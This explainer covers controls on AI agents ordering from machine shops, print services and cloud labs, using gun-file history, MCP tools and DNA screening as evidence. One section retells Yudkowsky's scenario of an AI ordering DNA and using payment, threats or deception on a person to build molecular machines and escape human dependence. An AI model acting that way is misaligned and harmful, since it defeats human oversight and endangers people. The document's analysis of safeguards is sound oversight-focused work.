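# Controlling AI agents' access to on-demand manufacturing: print services, machine shops, cloud labs and the record of gun-file controls

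## How a design file becomes a delivered part, and where it can be stopped

An on-demand manufacturing service makes custom parts from designs its customers upload, and usually quotes a price automatically. The customer may never speak to a machinist. Businesses use these services for prototypes, spare parts and short production runs. *Survey on Additive Manufacturing, Cloud 3D Printing and Services* (Baumann and Roller, 2017) compares the experience for private customers to using an online photo lab. Cloud labs offer a similar service to scientists, who specify an experiment remotely and have automated instruments carry it out.

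Some of the customers are now AI agents, which are AI models that use software tools to pursue a task over many steps, including tools that send messages or spend money. Most of what they order is harmless, but a person could use an agent to obtain a weapon or a dangerous organism, or an agent could order one without being asked. The nearest precedent is the effort since 2012 to stop people making guns from digital files, which provides much of the evidence on what controls can achieve.

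### The path of a bracket

Suppose a small company wants an aluminium bracket to hold a sensor on a machine frame. An engineer draws it in a computer-aided design (CAD) program, which saves a design file. The file describes the bracket's shape but contains no instructions for making it, so the same file can be used with several manufacturing processes. Baumann and Roller treat this as a requirement for a good printing service, since the customer should be able to pick a different type of printer from a menu without altering the model.

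*Best Online CNC Machining Services with Instant Quotes* (Edge, 2025), a buyers' guide on the website All3DP, describes the next steps. (All3DP may earn commission on the guide's links, and the guide says something positive about every firm it covers.) The engineer opens an account, which most services require, though a few will quote to guests, then uploads the file through the browser and chooses a material, a finish, a quantity and a tolerance, meaning how far a dimension may stray from the drawing. For an aluminium bracket, Edge suggests 6061, a common alloy. Software analyses the shape and returns a price and a delivery time, sometimes within seconds, often with advice on features that would be hard to machine.

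People review orders mainly when the part is difficult to make. According to Edge, simple parts in common materials are the most likely to get an instant price, while complex designs, tight tolerances and special finishes may go to an expert. A plain bracket may well reach the payment page before anyone has looked at it. Sorting orders by difficulty makes commercial sense, but difficulty has little to do with danger.

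When a customer pays, the service gets a name, an account and a delivery address. The order then goes to production, sometimes at a different company, which may not know who the customer is. Craftcloud, for example, is a marketplace with more than 150 partner manufacturers. Customers choose among them by price, speed and location, and Craftcloud manages the order and delivery. RapidDirect, a Chinese firm, uses more than 700 machines, some its own and some its partners'.

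A person or program must now turn the shape into a machine file, the instructions that one kind of machine follows. A 3D printer builds up an object, usually in layers, so its software cuts the shape into thin slices and plots a path for each one. In CNC machining, a computer-controlled tool instead cuts the part out of a solid block. The bracket's machine file is a long list of movements and speeds. A person reading it would struggle to recognise a bracket, and it need not contain the customer's name or any hint of what the part is for.

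The shop then cuts the part, inspects it, finishes the surface and hands it to a courier. Protolabs, in Minnesota, can ship some parts within one business day, while lead times at InstaWerk, in Stuttgart, start at around five business days. Many platforms let customers keep the file on the site, so reordering takes very little effort.

An order to a cloud lab follows much the same route, except that the customer submits a written protocol instead of a design file and usually receives data instead of a parcel. In *Biotech lab in the cloud lowers entry barrier to nanotech research*, an early post about a company called Emerald, Lewis hoped that prices of $1 to $100 per experiment would open molecular research to anyone with good ideas. A lab open to anyone has to decide how much to find out about its customers.

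### Five levels of control

People at five levels could stop the bracket, though nobody has a reason to. The people at each level see different things.

| Level | What the control is | Who acts | What they can see |
|---|---|---|---|
| File | A limit on publishing, sharing or possessing a design | Legislators, courts, websites that host designs | The design and whoever posted it, but seldom who makes the object later |
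| Service | Checks by the company that fills the order | The service and its partner shops | The customer's details, the shape, the material and the quantity |
| Machine | A feature that makes a machine refuse certain jobs | Makers of printers and machine tools, sometimes because a law requires it | The file for the job, but little about the person who sent it |
| Sales | A limit on selling the parts, kits or machines needed to make something | Sellers and their regulators | The buyer and the goods, but not what the buyer makes with them |
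| Agent | A limit on the AI agent itself, such as refusal, a spending cap or human approval of purchases | The AI developer, the business that deploys the agent, the user who funds it | The task in words, the budget and the steps the agent has taken |

Service-level control consists of customer screening, which checks who is ordering, and order screening, which checks the item. The bracket rightly passes both. Order screening is difficult because a part's shape seldom reveals its purpose. A machine shop that receives an order for one component has to judge it without seeing the rest of the assembly, and its staff may never learn what the rest was.

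How much each level matters depends on how the maker gets access to a machine. No service reviews what a person prints at home, so only controls on the file, the machine and the goods sold can affect that person. An AI agent that orders from a machine shop buys no printer or kit, so limits on selling those do not affect it, and most of the burden falls on the shop and whoever runs the agent. This is one reason to be careful when applying lessons from home-made guns to agents.

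Controlling the agent has no close counterpart in the older cases. The company that runs an agent may be able to read the task, and sometimes the reasons for it, before a design file exists, whereas a machine shop mostly sees the part's geometry. But a user can lie to an agent as easily as to a shop.

### The mail-order argument

The idea that an AI could act on the physical world by placing orders predates any AI agent able to do it. In a mailing-list reply headed *Re: Singularity in 18 months?*, Miller (1999) quoted Eliezer Yudkowsky, who later became one of the best-known writers on the dangers of AI. Yudkowsky had written that a person could email a DNA sequence to one supplier and have another turn the product into protein in about a week, or less "if you're an AI and you're willing to pay for FedEx overnight". Miller replied that one of the two orders was unnecessary.

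Yudkowsky developed the thought in *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk* (2008), a chapter in a book on global catastrophes. He answers the objection that a mind which thinks very fast poses no great threat because it still has to wait for slow hands. He asks the reader to picture humanity shut in a box, able to touch the outside only through a sluggish alien tentacle. People in that position would put their ingenuity into finding the shortest route to faster hands. The passage also appears in a Korean translation of the 2006 draft, *전세계적 위험에 인공지능이 미칠 수 있는 긍정적•부정적 영향*.

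Yudkowsky imagined how an AI with an internet connection could build molecular machines. The AI works out which proteins would do a useful job, then emails orders to laboratories that make biological molecules and deliver them by courier. Some of these laboratories already advertised a 72-hour turnaround. The AI finds one person online and uses payment, threats or deception to get them to combine the deliveries. This produces a crude molecular machine that accepts outside instructions, which the AI uses to build better ones until it no longer needs human help. Yudkowsky estimated that this would take about a week from when the AI could solve protein folding, the problem of how a protein's sequence determines its shape.

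Yudkowsky (2006) was explicit that this was only one route he could think of. A mind running a million times faster than his would have some 19,500 subjective years in that week to find a better one. The general claim is that an AI that finds one route closed can try another, and that whatever it gains on the way makes the next step easier. The argument does not establish that any AI would want to do this. Earlier in the same draft, he uses the name "Giant Cheesecake" fallacy for the mistake of inferring that a powerful AI will do something because it could. In *Transcript: Yudkowsky on Bankless follow-up Q&A*, a listener raises the slow-hands objection again, asking how an AI could use atoms with no agent in the physical world. Yudkowsky begins his answer with much the same picture, a very fast civilisation that starts out connected to the internet.

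A serious objection is that physical work is very hard to do remotely, because so much of it is finding out why something that should work doesn't. *Making Nanobots isn't a one-shot process, even for an artificial superintelligance* argues that self-replicating nanobots, if they are possible at all, would require focused physical research and the involvement of the best human-run laboratories, so internet access alone would not be enough.

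titotal (2023), in *"Diamondoid bacteria" nanobots*, has a case that shows what this means in practice. titotal, a computational physicist, traced the history of the Nanofactory Collaboration, a project from the early 2000s that hoped to assemble diamond structures molecule by molecule and to have commercial factories running by 2030. Almost all its members were theorists. They produced about a dozen peer-reviewed articles, among them a detailed simulation of a tool for setting a pair of carbon atoms on a diamond surface. Exactly one experimental team joined, under the physicist Philip Moriarty at the University of Nottingham. After ten months on diamond the team had a few poorly resolved images of the surface, and it switched to silicon, where it did much better. The probe tip was slow to repair once damaged, and good diamond surfaces took a lot of work to prepare. These are the kind of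 low-level problems, titotal observes, that a theorist easily misses.

This does not refute the chapter. Diamond is not protein, and Yudkowsky could reply that ten months of human difficulty is weak evidence about a mind far beyond the human level. But that reply depends on such a mind being able to deduce, from what people have already written, facts about tips and surfaces that specialists learned only by trying. If it could not, a week looks much too short.

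The objection applies to inventions, so it has less force in the ordinary case, where an agent orders a part that others have already designed and tested. An agent attempting something new would have to order, test and order again through companies that keep records, and each round would give somebody another chance to notice. The laboratories in Yudkowsky's sketch ask no questions, but some DNA suppliers now screen their orders voluntarily. Christine Wormuth of the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a security organisation, wants governments to make screening mandatory because voluntary measures can leave gaps.

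### Several checks in a row

No check on the path will catch everything, so how many bad orders get through depends a good deal on whether the checks miss the same ones. As an invented example, suppose that 1,000 bad orders must each pass three checks, one at the agent, one at the service and one at the machine, and that each check alone would stop 70% of them. If the checks fail independently, 300 orders get past the first, 90 get past the second and 27, or 2.7% of the original 1,000, get past the third. If all three checks miss the same orders, the 300 that get past the first also get past the other two, so 30% get through, about eleven times as many.

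Even partial overlap in what the checks miss can let many more bad orders through. Suppose that no check can recognise 100 of the 1,000 bad orders, perhaps because the parts look innocent to everybody, and that the checks fail independently on the other 900. A check that stops 70% of all bad orders must then stop 700 of those 900. About 10 of the 900 get past all three checks, as do all of the 100, so roughly 11% of the bad orders get through. A fourth check of the same sort would stop most of the 10 but none of the 100. To do better, it would have to use different information, for example by examining the customer when the other checks examine only the part's shape.

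The calculation also assumes that a customer who is refused gives up. An order on one path must get past every check, so the chances of a miss multiply, but a customer with several paths needs only one to succeed. If three services each independently have a 70% chance of refusing a bad order, all three refuse it only 34.3% of the time (0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7), and a customer who tries them all finds one that accepts it about 66% of the time. This illustrates Yudkowsky's remark about closed routes, and suggests that one careful company achieves rather little while its competitors are careless.

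The checks can also turn away honest customers. Suppose each of the three checks along the original path mistakenly refuses 1% of harmless orders, again independently, and that there are a million harmless orders alongside the thousand bad ones. Together, the three checks would stop 973 bad orders and nearly 30,000 harmless ones.

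## AI agents that order parts from print services and machine shops

The engineer with the aluminium bracket drew the part, got a price and paid, all on a screen. An AI agent that can operate a web browser can attempt all three steps on the same pages a person would use. Several companies now offer agents a more direct connection, mostly through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting AI agents to outside software and services.

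A company offers such a connection by running an MCP server, a program that gives the agent a list of tools. Each tool has a name, a set of inputs and a written description. An agent that needs a price picks the quoting tool, supplies the file and the material, and gets a quote it can use in its next step. The descriptions often include instructions, such as to check with the user before sending anything to a machine shop. These instructions work only if the model follows them, whereas a payment page that requires a card the agent doesn't have will stop the agent even if it ignores them.

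### Drawing the part

In May, *Introducing the Fusion MCP* (Krenisky, 2026) announced official MCP support for Fusion, Autodesk's program for designing parts and preparing them for manufacture. Agents could already advise a designer, but the new server lets them change the design itself, including repetitive edits and changes that take many steps. Krenisky hopes that people who have never used CAD will be able to describe an object and get a first version to refine. According to Anthropic's *Autodesk Fusion* (2026), connecting Fusion to Claude lets the model create, modify and inspect shapes in a live session on the user's own machine.

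*Autodesk Fusion MCP, explained* (2026) gives a more detailed account, though its publisher, Adam, sells a rival design agent and so has a reason to dwell on the limits. According to Adam, the user must have Fusion open with a file active before the agent can act. The agent then sends commands through the same programming interface that a script would use, and Fusion's own software does the geometry. In hands-on tests, the agent handled explicit requests well, such as a pyramid with stated dimensions or two dozen edges rounded to the same radius. It got loosely specified shapes, such as a badge, wrong more often than not. Adam doesn't give the number of attempts. The sensor bracket has a few flat faces and holes at known positions, so it looks much closer to the pyramid than to the badge.

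Agents can already run Fusion in the cloud, without an open desktop program, through Autodesk's *Fusion Compute MCP Server Public Beta*. In *Introducing the Autodesk Fusion Data MCP Server* (2026), Krenisky describes another server that lets an agent organise a project's folders and manage access to them.

By Adam's count, independent developers had made roughly a dozen servers for Autodesk's Fusion before the company released its own. The trade site Technologies.org (2026) reports in *Autodesk Opens Fusion to AI Agents as SendCutSend Banks $110 Million* that some of them let an agent run any Python code inside Fusion, while the official server is narrower and has better support. If Autodesk restricted what agents may draw through its own server, agents could still use the independent ones. Krenisky's announcement of the official server is about saving effort and does not mention designs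 an agent should refuse.

The Fusion server can't obtain supplier quotes, as Adam points out. However, COOLORANGE, an Autodesk partner, sells a connector between design data and the systems a manufacturer uses to track stock and orders. An assistant can use it to check whether a part is in stock, look up lead times and, with approval, start a purchasing request, according to Autodesk's *COOLORANGE brings ERP context to manufacturing design* (2026).

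### Getting a price and placing an order

Xometry, a marketplace that passes orders to a network of machine shops, prices designs instantly. After checkout, its experts review whether a shop can make the part as drawn, and Xometry then matches the order with a shop. An agent using the website therefore need not deal with anyone at the company before checkout.

It is less clear whether Xometry has built anything for agents that buy parts. Technologies.org reports that Xometry's developer pages now include an index written for AI agents, and takes this as a sign that the company expects a lot of traffic from them. But on its page for new developers, Xometry offers data on accepted jobs, production status and offers from its job board, and asks applicants for a "Partner Name", so the service seems to be for the shops that make the parts. An agent could use it to track a shop's workload, but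 a customer's agent would probably still have to order through the website.

SendCutSend, which cuts parts on its own machines, mostly from sheet and plate, publishes three files for agents and updates them daily. The first is an ordering guide that covers file formats, materials and design rules. The second is a catalogue of 178 materials, 151 hardware items and 25 finishes, with stock status and size limits. The third lists tolerances, bend parameters and material properties, which an agent can use to check a design before ordering. An agent can't place orders through the files, but it can avoid much trial and error by using them to find out, without asking anyone, that a sheet is out of stock or a part is too large. SendCutSend's software sends an order to the shop floor within seconds of checkout, according to Technologies.org.

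The Agent Fabrication Network gives AI agents tools for the whole process from design file to order, according to Drio's July 2026 directory entry, *Agent Fabrication Network (UFP) MCP server*. The agent submits a design file and receives offers from several makers, with prices, delivery dates and preview images. Available processes include 3D printing, CNC machining and sheet metal. The agent can wait up to about 40 seconds for makers that haven't yet answered. It can then change the material or quantity, add a deadline or budget, or restrict the offers to makers in one country.

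When the user picks an offer, the agent creates an order and gets a payment link to pass on to the user. The payment page collects the user's email and delivery address. Once the user has paid, the network automatically places the order with the maker. To reorder, the user needs only a part number, because the network keeps the design and can get new prices from all its current makers.

The user's payment is therefore the main step the network reserves for a person. This safeguard depends on the user controlling access to the card, because a payment link is an ordinary web address, and an agent with a browser and saved payment details might be able to pay without the user.

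A maker can ask questions about a part, which the agent finds when it checks the order's status. According to the tool's description, the agent should confirm its answer with the user before replying. The network removes contact details and links from the reply, so the maker sees plain text from the network's own account. This presumably stops customers and makers from dealing with each other directly. It also makes it harder for the machinist, who may be the first person to wonder about a part, to find out who wants it.

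The tool descriptions do not mention prohibited items, so a refusal would have to come from the agent, the network's own rules or the maker. Competition may not encourage makers to refuse. Technologies.org argues that once agents can collect quotes from many services at once, good ordering software stops being an advantage and the services are left to compete on price and speed. Drio's entry includes a tool that sorts offers by both. If the agent counts the delay, a maker who takes a day to ask what a part is for will appear lower on a list sorted by arrival date.

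Fractory, which arranges metal fabrication, is still building its MCP server and has opened a waiting list. It is considering features for price quotes, order tracking and reorders, and wants customers' input before deciding which to build first.

### Kiln: the user's own printer or somebody else's

Kiln is open-source software from a small company, Hadron Labs, that connects AI agents to the user's own 3D printers and to outside print services. By November 2026 it offered agents 880 tools. It works with Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini and any other agent that supports MCP, and users can run it with openly downloadable models such as Llama. A developer can train its own model to refuse certain jobs, but that doesn't restrict Kiln users who run other models.

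With a local printer, the agent writes the shape as code or downloads an existing model. Kiln checks whether the design will print, looking for walls thinner than the nozzle can make or overhangs that would sag. Slicing software then converts the design into instructions for the printer, and the print starts. The agent can watch through a camera, diagnose a failure, correct the settings and try again.

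By default, Kiln requires a person to approve every print, either in the AI app's dialog, by typing an on-screen code, or at the computer's command line. The user can suspend this requirement for up to a day or switch it off indefinitely for a particular printer. Kiln's package page advertises both "zero human intervention" and "you approve every print" because the two phrases describe different settings. Even when approval is off, somebody normally has to remove the finished part from the printer. Kiln records what is on the build plate and will not start a print that would run into it until a person or a camera check confirms that the plate is clear.

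Users without a printer can send the job through Kiln to Craftcloud's partner manufacturers. Kiln's *Craftcloud Integration Is Live* lists the steps: upload the model, request prices, choose a quote and a shipping option, create a cart and place the order. Craftcloud's public connection did not require a key, which normally identifies the software making a request. Kiln's developer presented this as a convenience because users could start ordering without signing up. It also meant Craftcloud could receive an order through Kiln without the account that most services require.

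Kiln has since added more steps between the agent and a completed order. Orders go through its own servers, which enforce a spending limit. The ordering tool has separate fields for proof that the user has approved a preview of the part and proof that they have approved the delivery address. The print service makes nothing until the user pays at its checkout, and Kiln's instructions to agents state that Kiln "cannot pay it for them". So an agent can do more alone on the user's own printer, where there is nothing to buy and the user can turn off the approval step, than through an outside service.

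Kiln's *Terms of Use* (2026) makes users responsible for what they make and for whatever their agents do, and requires them to obey the law, including firearms law. Kiln does not monitor, filter or restrict the shapes that people download, generate or print. Its automatic checks are meant to protect the printer and avoid failed prints, and do not depend on what the object is for. They block commands that would overheat the nozzle or reset the printer's built-in software, and stop parts that are too big for the machine.

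### How reliably agents do the work

Kiln's tool descriptions are more cautious than its advertising. One experimental tool generates a model from a written request, checks it, slices it and sends it to the printer, but stops before printing. Its description warns that AI-generated models may be unsafe or unprintable, and recommends designs from online libraries that people have already printed. For functional parts, Kiln steers agents to templates that it has verified at their smallest, default and largest dimensions, so the agent only has to fill in the numbers. This fits Adam's experience with Fusion, where agents did well when somebody else had already decided the shape.

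*AgentAM* (Ajenifujah and Barati Farimani, 2026) tested a narrower skill with a much larger sample. Its agent helps engineers choose settings for printers that melt thin layers of steel powder with a laser. If the melted pool is too shallow, the layers don't bond, and if it is too deep, it can leave pores. Droplets thrown out during melting can also spoil later layers. The agent, which ran on Claude Opus 4.5, reads a request in plain English, passes the laser's power and speed to models based on 279 simulations, and reports what they return without working out the physics itself.

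The researchers wrote 145 test prompts and ran the agent 725 times. It passed along the right inputs in 98.5% of the prompts that tested this. It respected every limit in all 65 runs that asked for the best settings within achievable limits. Without the tools, the same model invented tool calls or results in 80% of runs, so the software around the model accounted for much of the agent's reliability.

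Taking the goal literally also caused trouble, because the settings with the fewest droplets were often right beside the point where layers fail to bond. The researchers added a tool that keeps a safety margin, which raised the estimated chance of avoiding defects from 94% to 100% if the machine drifted by about 2%. The work was all simulated, with no parts printed, and the agent never had to design anything. Still, the results suggest that agents can reliably operate well-made manufacturing software if the right safeguards are built in.

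Buying things may go less smoothly. A benchmark by Visa found that AI shopping agents failed in 42.8% of runs, according to a headline on Technologies.org. The type of failure would matter a great deal for custom parts, because an agent that gives up at the checkout wastes some of the user's time, while one that orders the wrong part sets a machine shop to work on it. Small errors also add up over a long order. If an agent got each of six steps right 98.5% of the time, and its mistakes were independent, it would complete about 91% of orders without an error.

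The companies' own demonstrations do not show how often the whole process works. Kiln's package page shows an agent receiving a request for a sensor mount, checking the file, printing it and reporting back, but this is an example of intended use, not a record of a particular print. The developer ran 81 tests on the Craftcloud connection, according to Kiln's post. Those tests can show that the code works, but not that a part arrived and fitted. A useful case report would include the number of designs and orders the agent went through, each time a person stepped in, and whether the part did its job.

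### Is the loop closed?

A Technologies.org article argues that Autodesk and SendCutSend have together closed the loop between design and manufacturing, because software can now take a design to a finished part "without a human in the middle of every step". This is correct if it means only that some steps no longer need a person. But a design loop also requires the designer to learn from each part and improve the next, and the article explains why this is still slow. A coding agent can fail thousands of times at almost no cost, while each failed part uses up material, machine time and freight. The article also notes that staff at Xometry and SendCutSend check files after the order, and it acknowledges that the process still involves a person.

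Suppose the bracket needs five versions, each ordered after the engineer has tried the previous one, and delivery takes one business day. Protolabs can make each part in one business day at its fastest, so the five versions would take ten business days. At InstaWerk's five days per part, they would take thirty. An agent can shorten the wait by ordering five variants at once, but then it pays for all five and can't use what it learns from the first to improve the second.

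Services are trying to shorten the wait between ordering a part and receiving it. Digital Commerce 360 reported that Xometry introduced a new model for predicting lead times in March 2026, which Xometry said would extend one-day options to more materials and shapes. Xometry did not publish figures for the model's accuracy. For small plastic parts, a local printer already cuts the wait to the length of the print. The printer's camera can show that a print has come loose or tangled, but not that a bracket will crack after a month on a vibrating machine. Somebody has to fit the part and use it to find that out. The need for physical testing is slowly becoming less of an obstacle, but shorter lead times will not remove it.

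Designs that a shop can't make are becoming less of a problem. Technologies.org suggests watching for when an agent can learn that its part is unbuildable before anyone pays. Some of this checking is already possible. Kiln analyses a shape before printing it, and SendCutSend's engineering file lets an agent do some of the same checks for sheet metal. Machine shops are getting similar help. CloudNC's *CNC Quoting Software for Machine Shops* advertises a program that reviews a design for machining risks before the shop prices the job, typically in five to nine minutes per request. DigiFabster's agent reads emailed design files and drafts a ready-to-send quote, according to TCT Magazine's *DigiFabster launches AI Quote Agent for manufacturing shops*. These are the vendors' own descriptions, and shop staff still send the quotes. But a customer's agent could soon deal mainly with a shop's agent,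 with a person on each side checking the result only briefly.

Payment by a person has held up better. The Agent Fabrication Network and Kiln both leave payment to the user, and COOLORANGE's connector needs approval before it starts a purchasing request. Companies chose this arrangement and could change it without any technical advance. While it lasts, it protects users against an agent that orders something they didn't ask for, but it doesn't stop a user who wants a dangerous part, because that user will approve the purchase.

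The reviewer at the service is there to find parts that won't machine well, but is also the person who might object to an order. If software takes over the review, an order could reach production without anyone except the customer having looked at it. Digital Commerce 360 reports that Xometry's pricing software already analyses the part's geometry and the customer's purchasing history, both of which would be useful for screening orders. But the company would have to add that screening, since it can price a part without knowing what the part is for.

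## AI agents that run experiments in cloud labs

A cloud lab learns more about each order than a machine shop does, because it runs the whole experiment and must know which materials to use, how much of each, and what to measure at the end. Its staff could use this information to spot dangerous experiments. This matters more now that an AI model can design thousands of experiments in a few months.

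### From a protocol to data

Ginkgo Bioworks, which runs an automated lab in Boston, sells a menu of cloud-lab services. Customers can have a protein made and purified, find out how well it survives heating, or order fluorescent pixel art. The menu appears in Moltchat Agent Commons' *ginkgo-cloud-lab skill (K-Dense scientific-agent-skills)*, a copy of instructions for AI agents. The instructions cover choosing a protocol, preparing the inputs, getting a price and ordering, so an agent can buy an experiment much as it buys a bracket.

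Adaptyv Bio, in Lausanne, makes and tests proteins. People and AI agents can send it a protein's amino acid sequence through its website or a direct software connection. Its software works out a DNA sequence that encodes the protein, and automated equipment makes the protein and tests, for example, whether it binds to a chosen target. Remote OpenClaw's *Adaptyv Bio Foundry API*, another guide for agents, gives a turnaround of about 21 days.

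Smith, Wong and colleagues describe Ginkgo's lab in *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer*. The lab is made up of carts, each carrying one kind of instrument, such as a centrifuge, an incubator or a liquid dispenser. A robotic arm on each cart moves samples in and out of the instrument, and a track carries them between carts. The samples sit in plastic plates with 384 small wells, each of which can hold a separate reaction. A program called Catalyst turns each protocol into steps for the instruments, runs many protocols at once and collects the measurements. Experiments sometimes have to wait for a machine. When the lab was busy, some reactions meant to incubate for 20 hours stayed in the incubator for up to 30.

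Staff still prepare the chemicals, load them onto the carts and take the used plates away. They also fix problems the robots can't, such as an ingredient that forms solid particles and no longer dispenses accurately. They could notice something odd while doing this work, but someone loading a plate of standard chemicals may have no idea what the experiment is for.

### GPT-5's search for a cheaper way to make protein

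Language models were already operating lab equipment in 2023, when Coscientist combined GPT-4 with tools for searching the literature, running code and controlling instruments. ChemCrow gave a language model 18 chemistry tools and carried out a few syntheses under a workflow designed by experts. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) points out that automated labs are older than this approach. A-Lab combined robots, databases and machine learning to make inorganic materials. Language models made it possible to direct such labs more flexibly, but people still had to build a working lab.

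OpenAI and Ginkgo used a language model on a much larger scale to search for a cheaper recipe for making proteins without living cells, according to OpenAI's *GPT‑5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026). The method mixes DNA with the contents of broken-up bacteria and a long list of chemicals. Good recipes are hard to find because the ingredients affect one another. The team tested recipes with a green fluorescent protein, whose glow shows how much of it a mixture has produced.

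GPT-5 received a list of available ingredients with their prices and proposed mixtures, 78 to a plate, with four copies of each. Before a plate could run, software checked that the lab had the ingredients, that the volumes were within limits and that the plate included the necessary controls. Smith and colleagues asked for twice as many designs as they needed because some failed these checks. After each round, GPT-5 analysed the measurements, wrote notes on what might explain them and designed the next round.

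In six rounds over six months, the lab tested 29,527 different mixtures on 480 plates. The whole project covered about 36,000 mixtures on more than 580 plates. The best mixture made the protein for $422 a gram, 40% less than the previous record of $698, and produced 27% more protein per litre.

It is hard to tell how much of the improvement came from GPT-5. Performance jumped in the fourth round, but just before that, staff had switched to a different DNA design and improved the bacterial extract, and GPT-5 had gained internet access, data-analysis tools and a copy of the paper that reported the previous record. The winning mixture was also cheaper, at about $1,283 a litre against $1,676 for the earlier one, mostly because it used less extract and less DNA, by far the most expensive ingredients. But every reaction used the same amounts of both by default, so people had apparently fixed those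 amounts in advance. GPT-5 still had to find mixtures that made more protein with less of each.

The $422 figure also comes from tests that people ran by hand in small tubes. The same mixture produced only about a tenth as much protein per litre in the robots' plates, probably because less oxygen reached it. Another mixture did much better in the plates, with nearly three times the estimated yield of the previous record holder. OpenAI notes that the results cover one protein and one production system. The researchers also tried one of the mixtures on twelve other proteins, and it produced detectable amounts of nine.

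The restrictions on GPT-5 are the most useful part of the project for anyone interested in controlling agents. The model could only design mixtures of a fixed size from listed ingredients. Ginkgo's staff wrote all the instructions for the instruments, because Smith and colleagues wanted the model to concentrate on the biology. When GPT-5 suggested new ingredients in its notes, the staff asked it to rank them and bought the ones they could find for sale. An agent this restricted has few ways to cause harm, though the team had other reasons for the restrictions.

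Only two of the 480 plates had fundamental design flaws. On one, a programming mistake left only two sugars in each well, so no protein was made. The other flaw arose when GPT-5 tried to change the required amount of a basic ingredient to make room for more of the others. The resulting mixtures exceeded the size limit, but the software let them through, and the team then added a check. Here too, an instruction was dependable only once software enforced it.

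A model that can improve lab procedures could help almost anyone who works in a lab, including someone with bad intentions. OpenAI's *Measuring AI's capability to accelerate biological research in the wet lab* (2025) had already reported that GPT-5's changes made a standard procedure for copying DNA 79 times as efficient. After the Ginkgo project, OpenAI acknowledged that such results may have implications for biosecurity, which it assesses under its Preparedness Framework, its policy on dangerous capabilities. But expert staff were trying to help GPT-5 succeed, so the project is weak evidence about what a stranger with an agent could get a lab to do.

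### Protein designs that outside companies test

Two projects later in 2026 relied less on the lab. The AI finished its designs, and outside companies then made and tested them. Both projects involved binders, small proteins that attach to a chosen target and can serve as starting points for drugs.

In *Autonomous de novo protein binder design with Claude*, Shanehsazzadeh (2026) had two of Anthropic's models, Claude Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview, design protein binders for 16 targets. A third of the roughly 16,000-word prompt was scientific guidance, and the rest explained how to run a long project, including how to pace the budget and check results before reporting them. Each campaign lasted 24 or 48 hours, with $10,000 or $50,000 to spend on rented computing. The models read about the targets, chose where on each one a binder should attach, installed specialised design programs and returned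 30 ranked designs per target.

People made none of the design decisions. They chose the targets, approved access requests that had no scientific content, restarted sessions that had crashed and placed the orders. Adaptyv Bio and Twist Bioscience did the laboratory work. Shanehsazzadeh works for Anthropic, so it is reassuring that neither company knew which model had produced a design or how the model had ranked it.

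One target clumped together and gave no usable results. On the other 15, 354 of 1,320 designs bound (27%), and Claude found binders for 14 of those targets. In an earlier open competition to design binders for one target, RBX1, 9 of 245 new designs bound, compared with 28 of Claude's 90. Claude's best RBX1 design bound more than ten times as tightly as the competition's winner when the lab measured both on the same plate.

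During the campaigns, Claude had access to Gmail and Slack, within a list of approved network domains, but the researcher chose to have a person send the designs for testing. Adaptyv already takes orders from agents, so a similar project could easily let the model submit its own designs.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities*, published in November, tested whether a general-purpose model could design proteins using only reasoning and code. GPT-6.2 designed the shapes of small binders for five targets, then specialised models supplied the amino-acid sequences and selected the candidates for testing. Of 322 designs, 35 (10.9%) bound, including at least one for each target. The protein company Onava was OpenAI's partner for the laboratory tests, according to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *OpenAI发布GPT-6蛋白质设计预印本* (2026).

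A second set of tests started from antibodies that already worked. GPT-6 redesigned the parts that touch the target in six nanobodies (a small kind of antibody), and 128 of the 182 new versions bound. It also redesigned fragments of antibodies used as medicines, and 179 of 272 bound. The higher rates make sense because the model only had to preserve binding rather than create it.

These hit rates are a poor guide to which model is better. 凤凰网 compares OpenAI's 10.9% with the 19% in the original paper on RFdiffusion, a specialised design program. Claude's 27% is higher than both, but Claude used RFdiffusion and nine other programs to generate its designs, and the targets and tests were different. All three rates are high enough to make small orders worthwhile. If designs succeeded independently at OpenAI's rate, a batch of 30 would include at least one binder about 97% of the time. A lab therefore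 can't rely on the size of an order to tell a serious project from a casual one.

### What a cloud lab knows about its customers

Ginkgo's automatic checks were meant to establish whether an experiment would run. They didn't need to screen for danger, because the two companies had agreed on the experiment's purpose beforehand. An order from a new customer comes with no such agreement. According to Remote OpenClaw, Adaptyv requires software to present a token, a kind of password that the user gets from their account. The token links the order to an account but doesn't establish why the customer wants the protein.

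The EU Non-Proliferation and Disarmament Consortium (2025), a network of research institutes, warns that cloud labs could become targets of illicit procurement, in which someone uses an ordinary supplier to obtain what a weapons programme needs. It found that the labs' awareness of such risks "varies significantly". Researchers at RAND, an American policy institute, reviewed 15 cloud labs worldwide and considered how such labs could help people develop chemical or biological weapons. Their abstract, reproduced on Longterm Wiki, attributes the danger to automation and remote access, the same features that attract honest customers. A scientist who runs a client's experiment by hand will probably ask what it is for, but with automation that conversation may not happen.

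Laws written for other purposes cover part of the problem. Export controls restrict the transfer of certain materials, equipment and technical knowledge to other countries, so a lab with foreign customers needs to know where they are and what they will receive. The consortium wants labs to combine these checks with their work on biosafety, biosecurity and research security. Separate laws restrict who may handle the most dangerous pathogens. But in the United States, oversight of research applies mainly to federally funded work, according to *Anticipating Biological Risk*, a study from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. A private customer who pays a private lab for an experiment with ordinary materials may face few checks beyond the lab's own.

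### How DNA companies screen their orders

Companies that make DNA to order have dealt with the same problem for about twenty years. In 2006, journalists from the *Guardian* ordered a piece of smallpox DNA and had it sent to a residential address. *Preventing the Misuse of DNA Synthesis*, by the American think tank IFP, suggests that the controversy may have pushed governments and the industry towards screening, which scientists in the field were already discussing. A US advisory board reported on the issue in 2007.

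A company that screens thoroughly checks both the sequence and the customer. Software compares the sequence with those of known pathogens and toxins, and staff investigate close matches. Staff also verify the customer's identity and check that the customer has a good reason to want the material. The company needs both checks because a vaccine researcher may legitimately order part of a dangerous virus that a stranger at a home address should not receive.

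DNA sequences are easier to screen than machined parts because related organisms have similar DNA. A close match with a listed virus is strong evidence of what the customer has ordered. AI-designed proteins weaken this advantage because a new protein may have the same function as a known one but a dissimilar sequence.

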